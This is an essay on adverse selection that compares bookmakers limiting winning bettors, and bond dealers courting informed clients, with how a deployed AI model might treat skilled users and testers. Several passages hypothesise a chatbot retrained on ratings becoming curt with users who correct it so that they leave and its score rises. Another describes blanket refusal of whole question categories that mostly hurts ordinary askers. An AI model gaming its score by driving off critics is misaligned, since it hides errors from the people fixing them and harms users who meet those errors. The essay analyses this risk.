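# How deployed models can learn to exclude the skilled users who expose their errors

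## Adverse selection, skilled users and deployed models

Adverse selection occurs when an offer tends to attract especially the people who know that it is mispriced in their favour. The term comes from insurance, where the customers keenest to buy a policy are often those most likely to claim on it. Bookmakers have the same problem because customers choose which of the published odds to bet on, and those who notice wrong odds can profit from them. A bookmaker can respond by correcting the odds or by limiting those customers to trivial bets. A company that offers an AI model to the public can similarly correct the mistakes that skilled users find or exclude those users. If the model keeps learning from its users, it could come to exclude the skilled ones without anyone at the company deciding that it should.

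In March 2024 a Massachusetts resident wrote to the state's gambling regulator. He had been betting on professional basketball through a sportsbook (the American term for a sports bookmaker) and had found that it consistently priced one kind of bet, the same-game parlay, differently from its competitors. A same-game parlay wins only if several things all happen in one match, so the right price depends on how strongly they go together. For example, a team is more likely to win if its best scorer has a good night. The bettor thought the company's pricing software, which had its own way of estimating this connection, overestimated it. He bet accordingly and won. He could then stake no more than $10 on the sport, and when he asked why, a company representative told him his account was flagged as "sharp" on same-game parlays. His letter is one of dozens in the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's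 *Notice of Meeting and Agenda* (2024).

A limit of this kind restricts the customer but does not change the pricing method. The bettor did not report whether the company also repaired its software, and the software may not have been wrong. He allowed that the company might have been ahead of its rivals, and he attributed his wins partly to luck. The company could limit him without knowing whether its software was wrong, which is a large part of what makes limits attractive. The practice is current; CBS News' *Online betting companies lavish losers with rewards while capping winners* reported on it in October 2026.

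### Odds, margins and sharp bettors

European odds are the amount a winning bet returns per unit staked, including the stake. Odds of 2 on a coin toss are fair, since the bettor doubles his money half the time and loses it the other half. The fair odds for any outcome are 1 divided by its probability. Bookmakers aim to offer less than that, and the shortfall is their margin. *Beating the bookies with their own numbers* (Kaunitz, Zhong and Kreiner, 2017) illustrates this margin with roulette. An American wheel has 38 slots, 18 of them red, so fair odds on red are about 2.11. The casino pays 2 and earns about five cents on each dollar bet.

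The casino knows how many slots are red, but a bookmaker has to estimate the chance that a team wins, and the estimate can be off by more than the bookmaker's margin. Suppose the bookmaker thinks a team has an even chance and offers odds of 1.9. If the estimate is right, a bettor loses five cents on the dollar on average. If the team's real chance is 55 per cent, the same odds give him an average profit of four and a half cents. Odds are wrong, as the word is used here, when they give the bettor an expected profit. Wrong odds can come from a bad forecast, but Kaunitz and colleagues point out that bookmakers sometimes offer them on purpose, to attract customers or to balance the money bet on each side of a match.

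A sharp bettor is someone who finds wrong odds more often than most, which doesn't require a better forecast than the bookmaker's. Kaunitz and colleagues made no forecasts of football matches. They collected the odds that up to 32 bookmakers offered on the same match, used the average, adjusted for the bookmakers' margin, to estimate the real chance, and bet when a single bookmaker's odds were far enough above the average. After they had bet real money for a few months, bookmakers began to refuse or limit their bets. One bookmaker would accept only $1.25 where the researchers had been staking $50, and they gave up the experiment. A person can therefore know much less than a system about its subject and still be very good at noticing its errors.

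Winning is a poor test of a bettor's skill, because over a few dozen bets luck easily outweighs an advantage of a few per cent. Bookmakers look instead at how a customer bets. One measure is closing line value, which is how much better the customer's odds were than the final odds before the match. InGame, a gambling news site, quotes an executive of the sportsbook Fanatics who told regulators that nearly half of the customers it had limited were losing money with the company at the time. The claim helped the executive defend the company, but it is what one would expect if a bookmaker tries to identify skilled bettors before losing money to them. Bookmakers usually limit a customer by lowering the stake factor, the share of the normal maximum bet that the customer may place. They can also raise it. *Some Massachusetts Bettors Are Being Limited* (Dorson, 2025) reported that operators in the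 state were lowering limits for bettors who tend to win and raising them for those who lose.

### Akerlof's market for lemons

The economist George Akerlof gave the first formal statement of adverse selection in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), using the example of used cars. An owner learns over time whether a car is good or bad (a "lemon"), but a buyer cannot tell. Good and bad cars must therefore sell at the same price. That price reflects average quality, so it is too low for the owner of a good car, who keeps it. The average quality of the cars on sale then falls, buyers will pay less, and the owners of the next-best cars drop out too.

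This can go on until nothing sells. Akerlof gives a case in which cars range evenly in quality from 0 to 2, each owner values a car at exactly its quality, and buyers value it at 1.5 times its quality. Every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so they would trade if both could see its quality. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars worth 1 or less to them will sell. The average car on offer is then worth 0.5 to its owner and 0.75 to a buyer, who declines to pay 1 for it. Trade fails even though no one is cheating or irrational, because any price attracts cars that are worth less to buyers, on average, than that price.

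Insurers knew of the problem long before Akerlof, who took the name "adverse selection" from their textbooks. As the premium for an elderly applicant rises, the people who still want the policy are increasingly those who are sure they will need it. Akerlof also describes how insurers respond, which is more relevant to bookmakers than his example of used cars. Insurers sell mostly to groups of employees, who are healthy enough to hold a job. In his phrase, they "do their own 'adverse selection'" by choosing their customers rather than waiting for people to apply. One of the textbooks he quotes adds that insurers look more closely at anyone who asks for health cover before an agent has approached them.

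Like the buyer in Akerlof's used-car market, a bookmaker names a price and cannot control whom the price attracts. Akerlof's buyer cannot tell sellers apart, but an online bookmaker has a record of every bet each customer has made. It can therefore keep its price and remove the customers who exploit it, which is why betting markets limit individual customers instead of collapsing as Akerlof's market does.

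Adverse selection also supplies the standard defence of limits, which is that bookmakers would go out of business without some restriction. Columbia Magazine's *The Alarming Consequences of Legal Sports Gambling* treats this defence as reasonable, even while complaining about how companies apply the limits. Akerlof's argument does support some protection against informed customers, but a bookmaker can get that by correcting its odds or by setting one modest maximum for everybody, so justifying a $10 limit for one man requires a further argument about costs.

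### Skilled users of a deployed model

A deployed model is one that people are using. The company that runs it offers its answers to everyone on much the same terms, and the users choose the questions. Most users ask what they want to know. A few are skilled users, who find a system's errors more often than most people do because they are good at asking about the areas where it is weak. Their conversations will contain more errors than other people's, even though everyone uses the same model. A sharp bettor, for example, is a skilled user of a bookmaker's odds.

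Skilled users in this sense can have any motive. An accountant who keeps noticing that a chatbot misstates a tax rule is a skilled user on that subject, whether she complains, ignores the error or takes her questions elsewhere. Red-teaming is the narrower practice of probing a system for failures in order to report them. Red-teamers include employees and contractors of AI companies as well as outsiders.

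Exclusion means refusing, limiting or degrading service to a user, or driving the user away. The definition includes the milder forms because they can have the same effect as a ban. The Massachusetts bettor kept his account, but an account that accepts only $10 is of little use to someone who wants to act on what he has found. Similarly, an AI company could leave a troublesome user's account open while the model gave her answers so slow or evasive that she stopped asking.

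A deployed optimizer is a system in use whose behaviour is adjusted, by training or selection, to raise a measured score, such as the average rating users give its answers or the number who return the next day. Training changes the model itself in whatever direction has been raising the score. Selection is a cruder method in which the company runs several versions side by side and keeps the one that scores best. A model that its makers release and then leave alone is not a deployed optimizer, however much training it had beforehand.

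### Three ways exclusion arises

People can decide to exclude skilled users. For example, a trader at a bookmaker reads a customer's betting history and cuts his limit. Nigel Eccles, a co-founder of the sportsbook FanDuel, told the journalist Danny Funt that in the American industry, "if you win, they shut your account" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

A classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, can exclude skilled users if people build it to do so. For example, a currency broker can train a model to predict which clients' trades will lose the broker money, and then handle those trades differently.

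A system can also learn to exclude users because doing so raises a score. In a hypothetical case, a chatbot retrained on average user ratings becomes curt with people who correct it, they leave, and the average rises. Evidence is needed to establish how often anything like this happens. Neither the company nor the model has to intend the exclusion, which requires only that the score improves when critical users are absent and that the model's behaviour can affect who stays.

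These three cases differ in what people chose. The trader chose the customer. The broker's staff chose a target, costly trades, and let the program pick out the individuals. The chatbot's staff chose a score and may never have thought about skilled users. This difference affects what evidence an investigator could find. A trader may leave a note on the account, and a classifier has a label for what it predicts, but an investigator could detect a learned tendency only by comparing how the system treats different users, or which users stay and which leave.

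In real cases, exclusion can result partly from people's decisions and partly from the limitations of their software. In Danny Funt's Washington Post article *Sportsbooks use limits to restrict sharp bettors* (2022), Chris Fargis, a former head of the DraftKings sportsbook, said that large online operators have to automate some of their decisions about limits, and that the software often cannot limit a customer on only one type of bet. People at those companies chose to limit sharp bettors, but they may not have intended to limit a basketball specialist on tennis as well. Even so, software with this limitation is far from a system that learns to exclude users on its own.

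### Where the comparison with betting could fail

A bookmaker can easily measure the harm a sharp bettor does, because it loses every dollar he wins. A tester who finds a fault in an AI model takes no money from the company, but he may harm it in other ways. He may damage its reputation if he publishes the fault, take up staff time if moderators have to review what he did, or lower its score if his ratings enter an average that managers watch. These harms are more difficult to measure, and they fall unevenly within the company. The team that watches the score may be glad to see him go, even though the team that repairs the model would have wanted his report.

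The tester's report poses a deeper difficulty for the comparison, since it can make the tester's skill an asset to the company. Economists call this advantageous selection: when two parties want the same thing, the better-informed one's choices help the other. *Adverse and Advantageous Selection in the Laboratory* (Ali, Mihm and colleagues, 2021) compares the two kinds of selection. Pairs of players voted on whether to take a gamble, which went ahead only if both agreed, and only one of them knew how it would turn out. Where one player's gain was the other's loss, the uninformed player did best to refuse every time. Where they would gain or lose together, he did best to agree every time and let the informed partner decide. Participants handled the first situation better than the second, and Ali and colleagues attribute part of the gap to feedback, because a player who trusts an opponent sees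 the loss, while one who refuses a partner never sees what the gamble would have paid. When the experimenters revealed the missed outcomes, more players went along with a well-informed partner, while behaviour towards opponents hardly changed.

If companies resemble those players, an AI company could keep treating testers as sharp bettors long after doing so had stopped serving its interests, because its records would not include the reports it never received. This is an inference from a simple game with small stakes, and a company can learn in ways that a single player can't, such as by paying for tests and comparing the results.

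The veteran Las Vegas bookmaker Roxy Roxborough told Funt that sharp bettors who saw an obvious misprint in the odds used to point it out instead of betting on it, and that online betting had ended the personal relationships behind this custom. So whether someone profits from an error, as a bettor might, or reports it, as a tester does, depends partly on how the company has treated them.

Leaving an error in place also has different consequences for a bookmaker and an AI company. Odds that are too generous cost a bookmaker money mainly when somebody bets heavily on them, so the mistake may cost little once the sharp bettors are gone. A model's false answer about a drug dose harms people who don't know it is false. Excluding the tester who spotted it does nothing for them, and the company may suffer for it later. In this respect, exclusion seems worse for an AI company than for a bookmaker,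 though a company that judges itself by short-term results may not see it that way.

AI companies also lack the bookmaker's quick and public way of finding out who was right, which is to wait for the match to end. Many of a model's answers are never tested like that, so it can be hard to tell whether a user who keeps marking them down is an expert, is mistaken, or just dislikes the tone. A system that pushes away dissatisfied users in general would lose some skilled ones without targeting them for their skill.

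Motive also matters to an AI company, whereas a bookmaker loses the same amount to a sharp bettor whatever the bettor's intentions. Someone who tries to get dangerous instructions out of a model in order to report the weakness may type exactly what a person who wants the instructions would type, so intent can be the only difference between them. A company that suspends both accounts has excluded a researcher, though it may have been honestly trying to stop misuse.

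## When refusing informed customers pays and when serving them does

A company can refuse to serve customers who exploit its mistakes if it can identify them. Otherwise, it has to recover its losses from everybody. Economists have studied this problem most closely in financial markets, where dealers sell a share at one price, the ask, and buy it at a lower price, the bid. The gap between them is the spread. *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) showed that there would be a spread even if a dealer had no expenses and made no profit, because some of his customers know more than he does. Glosten and Milgrom allow that these informed customers may have no inside information and just be unusually good at interpreting public information, as many sharp bettors are.

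### A dealer who cannot tell customers apart

An asset will turn out to be worth either nothing or one dollar, with equal chance, so its fair price is 50 cents. Customers arrive one at a time, and each can buy one unit from a dealer or sell him one. A share m of them are informed, meaning they know the asset's value, so they buy if it is one dollar and sell if it is zero. The others trade for reasons of their own, such as needing cash, and are equally likely to buy or sell. The dealer knows m but not which customers are informed. Competition holds his expected profit on each trade to zero, so his ask must equal the asset's average value in the cases where a customer chooses to buy.

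If the asset is worth 1, all the informed customers buy and so do half of the others, so the chance of a purchase is m + (1 − m)/2, or (1 + m)/2. If the asset is worth 0, only uninformed customers buy, and the chance is (1 − m)/2. The two values were equally likely initially and the two chances add up to 1, so a dealer who sees a purchase should put the probability that the asset is worth 1 at (1 + m)/2. That is also the asset's expected value in dollars, so it is the ask. The same reasoning about a sale gives a bid of (1 − m)/2. The spread between the bid and the ask is therefore m.

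With one informed customer in ten, the ask is 55 cents and the bid is 45. An uninformed buyer pays 5 cents more than the asset is worth on average, while an informed buyer pays 55 cents for an asset worth a dollar and gains 45. Nine uninformed customers together lose what one informed customer gains, and the dealer breaks even. Everyone faces the same spread, but it only reduces the informed customers' profit, so the uninformed bear the whole cost of having them in the market.

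They also get something in return, because trades move the dealer's prices towards the truth. If m is the share of customers who are informed, each purchase multiplies the odds that the asset is worth 1 by (1 + m)/(1 − m), and each sale divides them by the same amount. When a tenth of customers are informed, the dealer needs about 230 trades on average to go from even odds to 99 to 1. When a fifth are informed, he needs about 60. In general, according to Glosten and Milgrom, doubling a small m roughly doubles the spread at any given state of the dealer's beliefs and quarters the time he takes to learn the value.

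The analysis so far assumes that uninformed customers trade at any price. When Glosten and Milgrom let them refuse bad prices, they found that too many informed customers could leave the dealer with no price at which he broke even. The market would then close, as Akerlof's market for used cars does. Once it closes, the dealer can no longer learn from trades what the informed customers know. Glosten and Milgrom added that the market stays closed until those customers leave or their information gets out some other way.

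### Refusing the skilled bettor

An online bookmaker knows who is betting. Suppose it considers a match even and offers odds of 1.91 on each side. Ordinary bettors, who win half the time, lose an average of 4.5 cents per dollar bet, while a skilled bettor who wins 55 per cent of the time gains an average of 5.05 cents. The break-even rate at these odds is 52.4 per cent, so a few extra wins per hundred bets can determine whether the bookmaker makes or loses money on a customer.

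If s is the share of all money staked that comes from skilled bettors, the bookmaker's profit in cents per dollar is 4.5 × (1 − s) − 5.05 × s. This reaches zero when s is about 0.47, so a bookmaker could take almost half its stakes from skilled bettors without losing money. But refusing skilled bettors saves it about 5 cents on every dollar they would have staked, whatever the value of s. The table shows the bookmaker's expected profit on $100,000 of bets, and what it would earn if it refused the skilled bettors' money and kept the rest.

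| Skilled share of money staked | Profit serving everyone | Profit refusing skilled bettors |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $4,309 | $4,410 |
| 10% | $3,545 | $4,050 |
| 30% | $1,635 | $3,150 |
| 47% | $12 | $2,385 |

The bookmaker could instead do what Glosten and Milgrom's dealer does and offer everybody a worse price. If skilled bettors supply a tenth of the money, it can restore its margin of 4.5 cents per dollar by cutting the odds from 1.91 to about 1.89. Ordinary bettors would then lose about 5.5 cents per dollar instead of 4.5. The best economic argument for limiting individual customers is therefore that ordinary bettors can get better odds when the skilled ones are gone. But this depends on competition, because a bookmaker without rivals could exclude the skilled bettors and keep the savings.

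### What a losing customer can be worth

Refusal is always the better choice in these calculations because the odds are held fixed. But a bet from someone who is usually right is also evidence about the match, and the bookmaker can use it to change its odds before other people bet.

Suppose the skilled bettor stakes $1,000 on the home team, and the bookmaker correctly infers that the home team's real chance is 55 per cent. The bookmaker expects to lose $50.50 on his bet. The value of what it has learned depends on how later customers bet. If they split their money evenly between the teams, the wrong odds don't reduce its total profit, because higher profit on away bets offsets lower profit on home bets. But home teams often have more supporters. If 60 per cent of the later money goes on the home team, the bookmaker keeps only 2.6 cents per dollar at the old odds. By cutting the home odds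 to about 1.74 and raising the away odds to about 2.12, it can get back to 4.5 cents however the money splits. The correction is then worth about 1.9 cents on each dollar later bet by others.

If later bettors bet $10,000, the bookmaker gains $191 from the better odds and ends up about $140 ahead from having served the skilled bettor. If they bet only $1,000, it gains $19 and ends up about $31 worse off than if it had refused him. In this example, the bookmaker breaks even on serving him at roughly $2,600 of later bets.

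In general, serving a customer pays when M + G is greater than zero, where M is the company's expected margin on that customer and G is the extra margin it earns from everyone else because of what it learns from him. Some bookmakers accept sharp bettors for roughly this reason. The dealer in Glosten and Milgrom's model could not do the same, because he had to break even on every trade. They recognised this as a flaw and pointed out that everyone in their example could be better off if the dealer took losses on some trades and recovered them on others.

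G includes only what the company would not have learned anyway. If rival bookmakers have already moved their odds, a bookmaker can copy them for free, much as Kaunitz and colleagues estimated the chances in football matches by averaging published odds. A sharp bettor who arrives after the rest of the market has moved therefore adds nothing to G, but costs the bookmaker as much as one who arrives before it.

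G is also much harder to measure than M. A bookmaker can read a customer's winnings from his account, but the benefit of better odds is spread over thousands of other people's bets, so someone who reviews accounts one at a time will miss it. The company also cannot easily find out what it would have learned from a customer it has refused. The players whom Ali and colleagues studied had the same difficulty.

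### Dealers who compete for informed traders

Governments and large investors mostly trade bonds "over the counter", which means that clients ask dealers for prices directly and the dealers know who is asking. A dealer could therefore quote a terrible price to a hedge fund with a good record, or refuse to deal with it. *Information Chasing versus Adverse Selection* (Pinter, Wang and Zou, 2022) presents a model in which dealers instead offer informed traders better prices than other clients get, to learn from them.

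The model has one speculator, at least two dealers, and L ordinary traders. The asset is worth either 1 or −1 with equal chance, so its fair price is 0. (The negative value keeps the algebra symmetrical.) Before trading, the speculator pays for research that identifies the true value with probability (1 + η)/2, where η measures the quality of the research from 0 (worthless) to 1 (perfect). She then asks every dealer for both a buying and a selling price for q units, without revealing whether she wants to buy or sell, and trades with the dealer who offers the best terms. Nobody else sees whether she bought or sold. Each ordinary trader then buys or sells one unit at the best price on offer, whatever it is.

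The dealer who traded with the speculator now has an advantage over the other dealers. If the speculator sold, the asset is probably worth −1, so this dealer lowers its prices. The lower prices attract ordinary traders who want to buy, and leave those who want to sell to its rivals. The rivals know they will tend to win the trades that an informed dealer did not want, so they quote more cautiously. This problem is called the winner's curse. Their caution lets the informed dealer trade with the public at a profit, which Pinter and colleagues calculate as Lη/2.

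Against this, the dealer expects to lose η on each unit it trades with the speculator, less whatever it charges her. Call that charge a; it is the distance between the fair price and the price she gets. Dealers compete for her order until the winner expects to break even, which gives

a = η − Lη/(2q).

The first term is the usual protection against adverse selection, and the second is a discount for information. If the speculator's research is right 60 per cent of the time (η = 0.2) and there are 100 ordinary traders, the dealer would charge her 0.075 per unit on an order of 80 units but pay her 0.05 per unit on an order of 40. If there are no ordinary traders to profit from later, the discount disappears and a equals η. The speculator then gains nothing by trading, so the price excludes her as effectively as a refusal would.

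Pinter and colleagues then work out what size of order she will choose. With an order of q units, she does best to improve her research until the next improvement costs as much as it earns her on those units. But competition between dealers gives her the entire value of the information, Lη/2, so over the whole game she does best to improve her research until the next improvement costs L/2. Both conditions hold only when q is L/2, and at that size the two terms in the formula cancel, so the speculator pays no spread.

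This result is bad for ordinary traders. With 100 of them and η at 0.2, the speculator trades 50 units and makes 10 on average, before paying for her research. The ordinary traders pay an average spread of 0.1 each, or 10 in total. As in Glosten and Milgrom's model, the uninformed cover the gains of the informed. In my betting example above, correcting the odds left the bookmaker's margin per dollar no higher than it had originally intended, whereas these dealers use what they learn to trade against their other clients.

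Under this model, a company also cannot get the same information cheaply by accepting only tiny orders. The speculator buys better research when she can trade more, so a dealer who capped her at one unit would soon have little to learn from her. Similarly, a bettor who can stake only $10 has little reason to spend a week studying basketball.

Pinter and colleagues also show that, in markets that work differently, whether the discount outweighs the protection depends on how the information's value to the dealer grows with the gap it implies between the asset's true value and its usual price. If a 1 per cent larger gap makes the information less than 1 per cent more valuable, the discount outweighs the protection. When returns diminish in this way throughout, better-informed traders place smaller orders and get better prices. With increasing returns, they place larger orders and get worse prices.

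The pattern reverses across trades by the same client. A dealer may know that a fund is usually well informed without knowing how much it knows today, and the fund can disguise a strong opinion as a weak one. Pinter and colleagues show that the dealer must then charge the fund more for the trades on which it knows most. A dealer can therefore welcome a skilled client and still be wary of that client's most confident orders.

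### Evidence from the bond market

Pinter and colleagues tested both predictions on nearly all trades in British government bonds (gilts) between August 2011 and December 2017. They classed clients as informed if they were in the top third of hedge funds and asset managers by trading profit relative to volume. At the same dealer on the same day, these clients got prices about half a basis point (0.005 per cent) better than insurers, pension funds and other less sophisticated clients, a difference of about £500 on a £10 million trade. But the same informed client got worse prices in months when its trades better predicted price movements. Dealers also did better in trades with less sophisticated clients in months when they gave informed clients better prices.

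The first finding may be partly circular, since clients who get good prices will have higher profits for that reason alone. Pinter and colleagues also ranked clients by how well their trades predicted returns over the next 20 days, which is less open to this objection. With this ranking, the advantage shrank to between 0.3 and 0.45 basis points.

*Dealers, Information, and Liquidity Crises in Safe Assets* (Czech and Monroe, 2025) found a much larger effect in the gilt crisis of September 2022, when a government budget announcement set off a collapse in bond prices and pension funds had to sell. Czech and Monroe identified informed investors by their trading record in the month before, and compared clients who traded with the same dealer within the same half hour. During the crisis, informed clients paid about 15 basis points less than others, in a market where the average cost had been 3.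 Dealers who had just handled more informed orders then charged their other clients about 10 basis points more. These dealers also made an extra 30 to 60 basis points per trade in the anonymous market where dealers trade with each other. Informed clients got no discount on bonds with less than ten years to run. The prices of those bonds depended less on news about the crisis, so the missing discount supports the idea that dealers were paying for information.

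Before the crisis, though, informed investors in Czech and Monroe's data paid slightly more than others. Livdan (2025), in *Discussion of Czech and Monroe*, objected that the theory should apply in normal times too, as Pinter and colleagues had found. The results could be compatible, because the two studies define informed clients differently and an effect of half a basis point may be too small to show up in a few weeks of trading. Livdan also doubted that a dealer's information would stay valuable for long, because the market had only 17 dealers and all of them were probably learning from informed clients at once.

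Other evidence fits the older theory. In the market for German government bonds, *OTC Discount* found that trading methods cost more when their orders carried more information. The safest conclusion is that dealers sometimes try to attract informed clients with a discount, which is usually small but can become large when information is suddenly scarce.

### What decides between exclusion and courtship

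The number of later customers matters most. In Pinter and colleagues' formula, the discount grows in proportion to L, and in the betting example, whether the $1,000 bet was worth taking depended on how much other people staked afterwards. For a deployed model, the later customers are the users who would run into the same error if nobody corrected it. A popular chatbot has millions of users, so a tester who finds that it misstates a common drug dose is potentially worth far more to the company than any sharp bettor is to a bookmaker. A tester who finds an error that only specialists would trigger is worth less commercially, even if the error is dangerous.

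The company also has to be able to act on what it learns. A bookmaker can change its odds within seconds, and the dealers in the model adjust their prices before the ordinary traders arrive. If they could not, G would be zero and a skilled customer would only lose them money. An AI company acts by correcting its model, either by retraining it or by adding a filter or an instruction. This can be slow, and a correction in one place can cause errors in another. Meanwhile, a skilled user's poor ratings can lower the average on the day she gives them. A company that judges its model week by week could see her as a burden for months before her reports led to any visible improvement.

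Competition leads the dealers in Pinter and colleagues' model to pay for information, but Leach and Madhavan (1993), in *Price Experimentation and Security Market Structure*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, a single dealer may experiment with its prices, at a cost, to draw out more informative orders, but competing dealers will not, because their rivals would share the benefit without sharing the cost. The results seem to differ because of who can use the information afterwards. Pinter and colleagues assume that a trade stays private, and they show that dealers lose their reason to attract informed traders if everyone can see it. They cite the Frankfurt stock exchange, where dealers knew who was trading but trades became public immediately, and where trades that were probably informed got worse prices.

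By the same logic, an AI company would have more commercial reason to welcome a tester who reports to it privately than one who publishes, because competitors can use a published report to check their own models. But competition for users gives the company more reason to welcome both. If people can easily switch to a more accurate model, the company gains more from correcting each error, whether the report was private or published.

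All of this assumes that the company can tell skilled users from the rest. If it can't, it is in the position of Glosten and Milgrom's dealer, and making the model more guarded with everyone is its equivalent of a wide spread. For example, a company that can't distinguish researchers from criminals might have the model refuse a whole category of questions, which would mostly hurt people with ordinary reasons for asking.

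Even when a company would gain by keeping a skilled user, it may underestimate the benefit. Suppose, with invented figures, that handling a tester's complaints costs $500 in staff time, and that she finds an error which 2,000 other users would otherwise have met. If the company values each avoided error at $1, her report is worth $2,000 and it should keep her. But if it notices only the errors that users complain about, and one user in ten complains, her report appears to be worth only $200. Since that is less than the $500 cost, the company would let her go. A bookmaker is less likely to make this mistake, because its losses from wrong odds eventually appear in its accounts whether or not anyone complains.

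## How bookmakers identify and limit winning bettors

Winnings are a poor guide for a bookmaker trying to identify and limit skilled bettors. Suppose skilled bettors win 55 per cent of their bets at odds of 1.91, ordinary bettors win half of theirs at the same odds, and everyone stakes the same amount each time. If the bookmaker limited everyone who was ahead after 50 bets, it would miss about 39 per cent of the skilled bettors and limit about 34 per cent of the ordinary ones.

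### What a bookmaker records

An online bookmaker knows who placed each bet, when, on what, at what odds and for how much, and it also sees much of what customers do between bets. A betting shop that takes cash from a stranger has almost none of this information. The Wall Street Journal's *A Psychiatrist Tried to Quit Gambling Betting Apps Kept Her Hooked* (2025) reported that betting companies track, around the clock, how long customers spend on the app, how much they gamble, which kinds of bets they choose and how much they lose.

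Staff can notice some betting patterns without any calculation and flag the bets individually. CBS Sports' *Massachusetts regulators probe sportsbooks limiting expert bettors* reports that executives described several of these patterns at a hearing in September 2024. A customer who usually bets $25 might suddenly try to bet $5,000, or a group of customers might all back the same outcome at once, which suggests they are working together. The executives spoke most about courtsiding, in which someone at the stadium sees a goal or a basket and bets on it a second or two before the bookmaker adjusts its odds.

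Most skilled betting is less conspicuous, so bookmakers also look at closing line value.

### Why the closing line reveals skill before profit does

The simplest way to calculate closing line value is to divide the odds a customer took by the final odds. Suppose a customer takes odds of 1.91 on the home team in the morning, and by the start of the match, news and other people's bets have brought the odds down to 1.74. Dividing 1.91 by 1.74 gives about 1.10, so the customer beat the closing line by 10 per cent. Part of that only covers the bookmaker's margin. At the margin used in the earlier examples, closing odds of 1.74 imply that the team has a 55 per cent chance of winning and that fair odds would be 1.82. The customer beat the fair odds by 5 per cent, which is also his expected profit on the bet if the closing odds are right.

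None of this depends on the result of the match, so the bookmaker can calculate it before the match begins. A one-dollar bet at odds of 1.91 either gains 91 cents or loses the dollar, so it takes many bets for the results to reveal an advantage of a few cents per bet. Odds usually move much less than that between the bet and the match, so a bookmaker can notice much sooner that the odds tend to shorten after a customer bets.

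A bookmaker needs roughly (2σ/d)² bets to tell a customer's average from the ordinary average with reasonable confidence, where d is the gap between the two averages and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the figure varies from bet to bet. For profit, the skilled bettor's average is 9.55 cents per dollar better than the ordinary bettor's, and σ is about 95.5 cents, so the bookmaker needs about 400 bets. For closing line value, if the odds move an average of 5 per cent in the skilled bettor's favour and zero for the ordinary bettor, and σ is 10 per cent, the bookmaker needs about 16 bets. I invented the figures for closing line value, but profit would still require far more bets under most plausible ones.

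The method depends on the closing odds being more accurate than the earlier ones. That is a reasonable assumption for a big match, because many people bet on it and news keeps arriving. In a minor league, the closing odds may just be the uncorrected opening odds, so a bettor who was right about the match would get no credit. The bookmaker can also distort the measure by cutting its odds every time a particular customer bets, which makes him appear to beat the closing odds whether or not he knows anything. Live bets have no closing odds in this sense, because customers place them after the match has started.

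Closing line value also doesn't separate customers who understand basketball from customers who compare prices. A customer who looks for odds that differ from the average, as Kaunitz and colleagues did, will beat the closing line whenever the bookmaker later moves its odds back towards those of its rivals. The bookmaker has little reason to care which kind of customer it has, since both cost it money.

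### How the stake factor works

A bookmaker calculates a customer's betting limit by multiplying its normal maximum for that kind of bet by the customer's stake factor. If the normal maximum on a match is $1,000, a customer with a stake factor of 5 per cent can bet $50. On an obscure event with a normal maximum of $100, the same customer can bet $5. Some companies may also set separate factors for different sports, and the Massachusetts Gaming Commission asked operators to report each one.

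Bookmakers don't publish how they turn a customer's record into a stake factor. When the Massachusetts Gaming Commission held a public meeting on wagering limits in May 2024, Bally's was the only operator that came (*Meeting Minutes*, 2024). DraftKings wrote that a meaningful discussion would involve disclosing confidential risk management practices (Vixio, *Operators No-Show At Massachusetts Roundtable On Wagering Limits*), and FanDuel gave a similar reason. The large companies that missed the May meeting came to the hearing in September, where they described the warning signs above but gave no formula.

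The customer typically learns of the limit when he tries to place a bet and the app accepts only a smaller one. Dorson reported that Massachusetts commissioners thought this often happened without warning or explanation. In February 2026 they approved a rule requiring notice within 48 hours, according to Edelstein (2026) in *If You Get Limited In Massachusetts, You'll Now Know Why*. One commissioner, Eileen O'Brien, had complained that the companies' published rules referred only vaguely to management's "sole discretion", according to Vixio's *Massachusetts Regulators Question Wager Limits Imposed By Sportsbooks*.

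Bookmakers still offer the same odds to customers they haven't restricted. Andi Peters, a retired partner in an accountancy firm, told the Racing Post in *Betting account restrictions on the rise* that he could not understand why a bookmaker would refuse his bet on the golfer Rory McIlroy at 10-1 when his wife or son could have the same bet. He estimated that he now bets about a twentieth of what he did ten years ago.

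### What Massachusetts found

The most detailed public evidence on who gets limited comes from operators' answers to three requests from the Massachusetts Gaming Commission. In December 2024, its staff asked for the stake factor, closing line value and VIP status of every customer whose stake factor was above or below normal. They asked in April 2025 how the companies decide on limits, and in June for updated figures on the customers in the first request. Carrie Torrisi, who runs the commission's sports betting division, reported the results in September 2025.

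On average, the operators had lowered the limit on 0.64 per cent of their accounts. The table shows how severe these limits were and what each band would mean for a bet with a normal maximum of $1,000.

| Stake factor | Share of limited accounts | Accounts per 100,000 | Largest bet allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 12.7% | 81 | Under $10 |
| 1–24% | 57.6% | 369 | $10 to $240 |
| 25–49% | 11.9% | 76 | $250 to $490 |
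| 50–74% | 14.3% | 92 | $500 to $740 |
| 75–99% | 3.4% | 22 | $750 to $990 |

Torrisi also reported that bookmakers were more likely to lower the limits of customers who consistently beat the closing line, and to raise the limits of those who didn't. She concluded that the correlation was real but gave no figure for its strength, and noted that other factors probably matter too.

For customers with a normal stake factor, the staff asked only for a headcount. Torrisi's analyst could therefore compare customers whose limits had gone down with those whose limits had gone up, but could not tell how many people regularly beat the closing line and kept their normal limit. Without that number, nobody can use the results to work out a skilled bettor's chance of being limited.

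The 0.64 per cent figure doesn't show what share of skilled bettors are limited either. Operators had been saying that they limit very few people; BetMGM put its share in Massachusetts at about 1 per cent, according to Legal Sports Report's *MA Sports Betting Operators Discuss When They Limit Bettors*. A commissioner quoted in the Daily Hampshire Gazette accepted that Torrisi had confirmed this. But skilled bettors are also few. If one account in a hundred belonged to a skilled bettor, a company could limit nearly two-thirds of them and still limit only 0.64 per cent of its accounts.

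The most surprising result came from the follow-up request. Most customers' stake factors did not change over six months, even when their closing line value changed substantially. Customers who can stake only a few dollars have little reason to keep betting, so bookmakers may have sensibly ignored changes based on a handful of small bets. But companies may also rarely review a limit after setting it. One option Torrisi gave the commissioners was to require operators to review every limited customer by hand every six months, which suggests she doubted that all of them already did so. If limits do last this long, a bettor who beat the closing line by luck for a few weeks could stay limited long after his results returned to normal.

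### Raised limits and VIP customers

Bookmakers can use the same records to find customers who lose. In the Massachusetts data, customers with raised limits were far more likely to be VIPs, and very few limited customers were. VIPs often have a personal host at the company who sends them credits and other rewards. The Wall Street Journal reported that hosts can see when a customer last used the app and offer incentives to bring back the most valued gamblers, who lose the most money.

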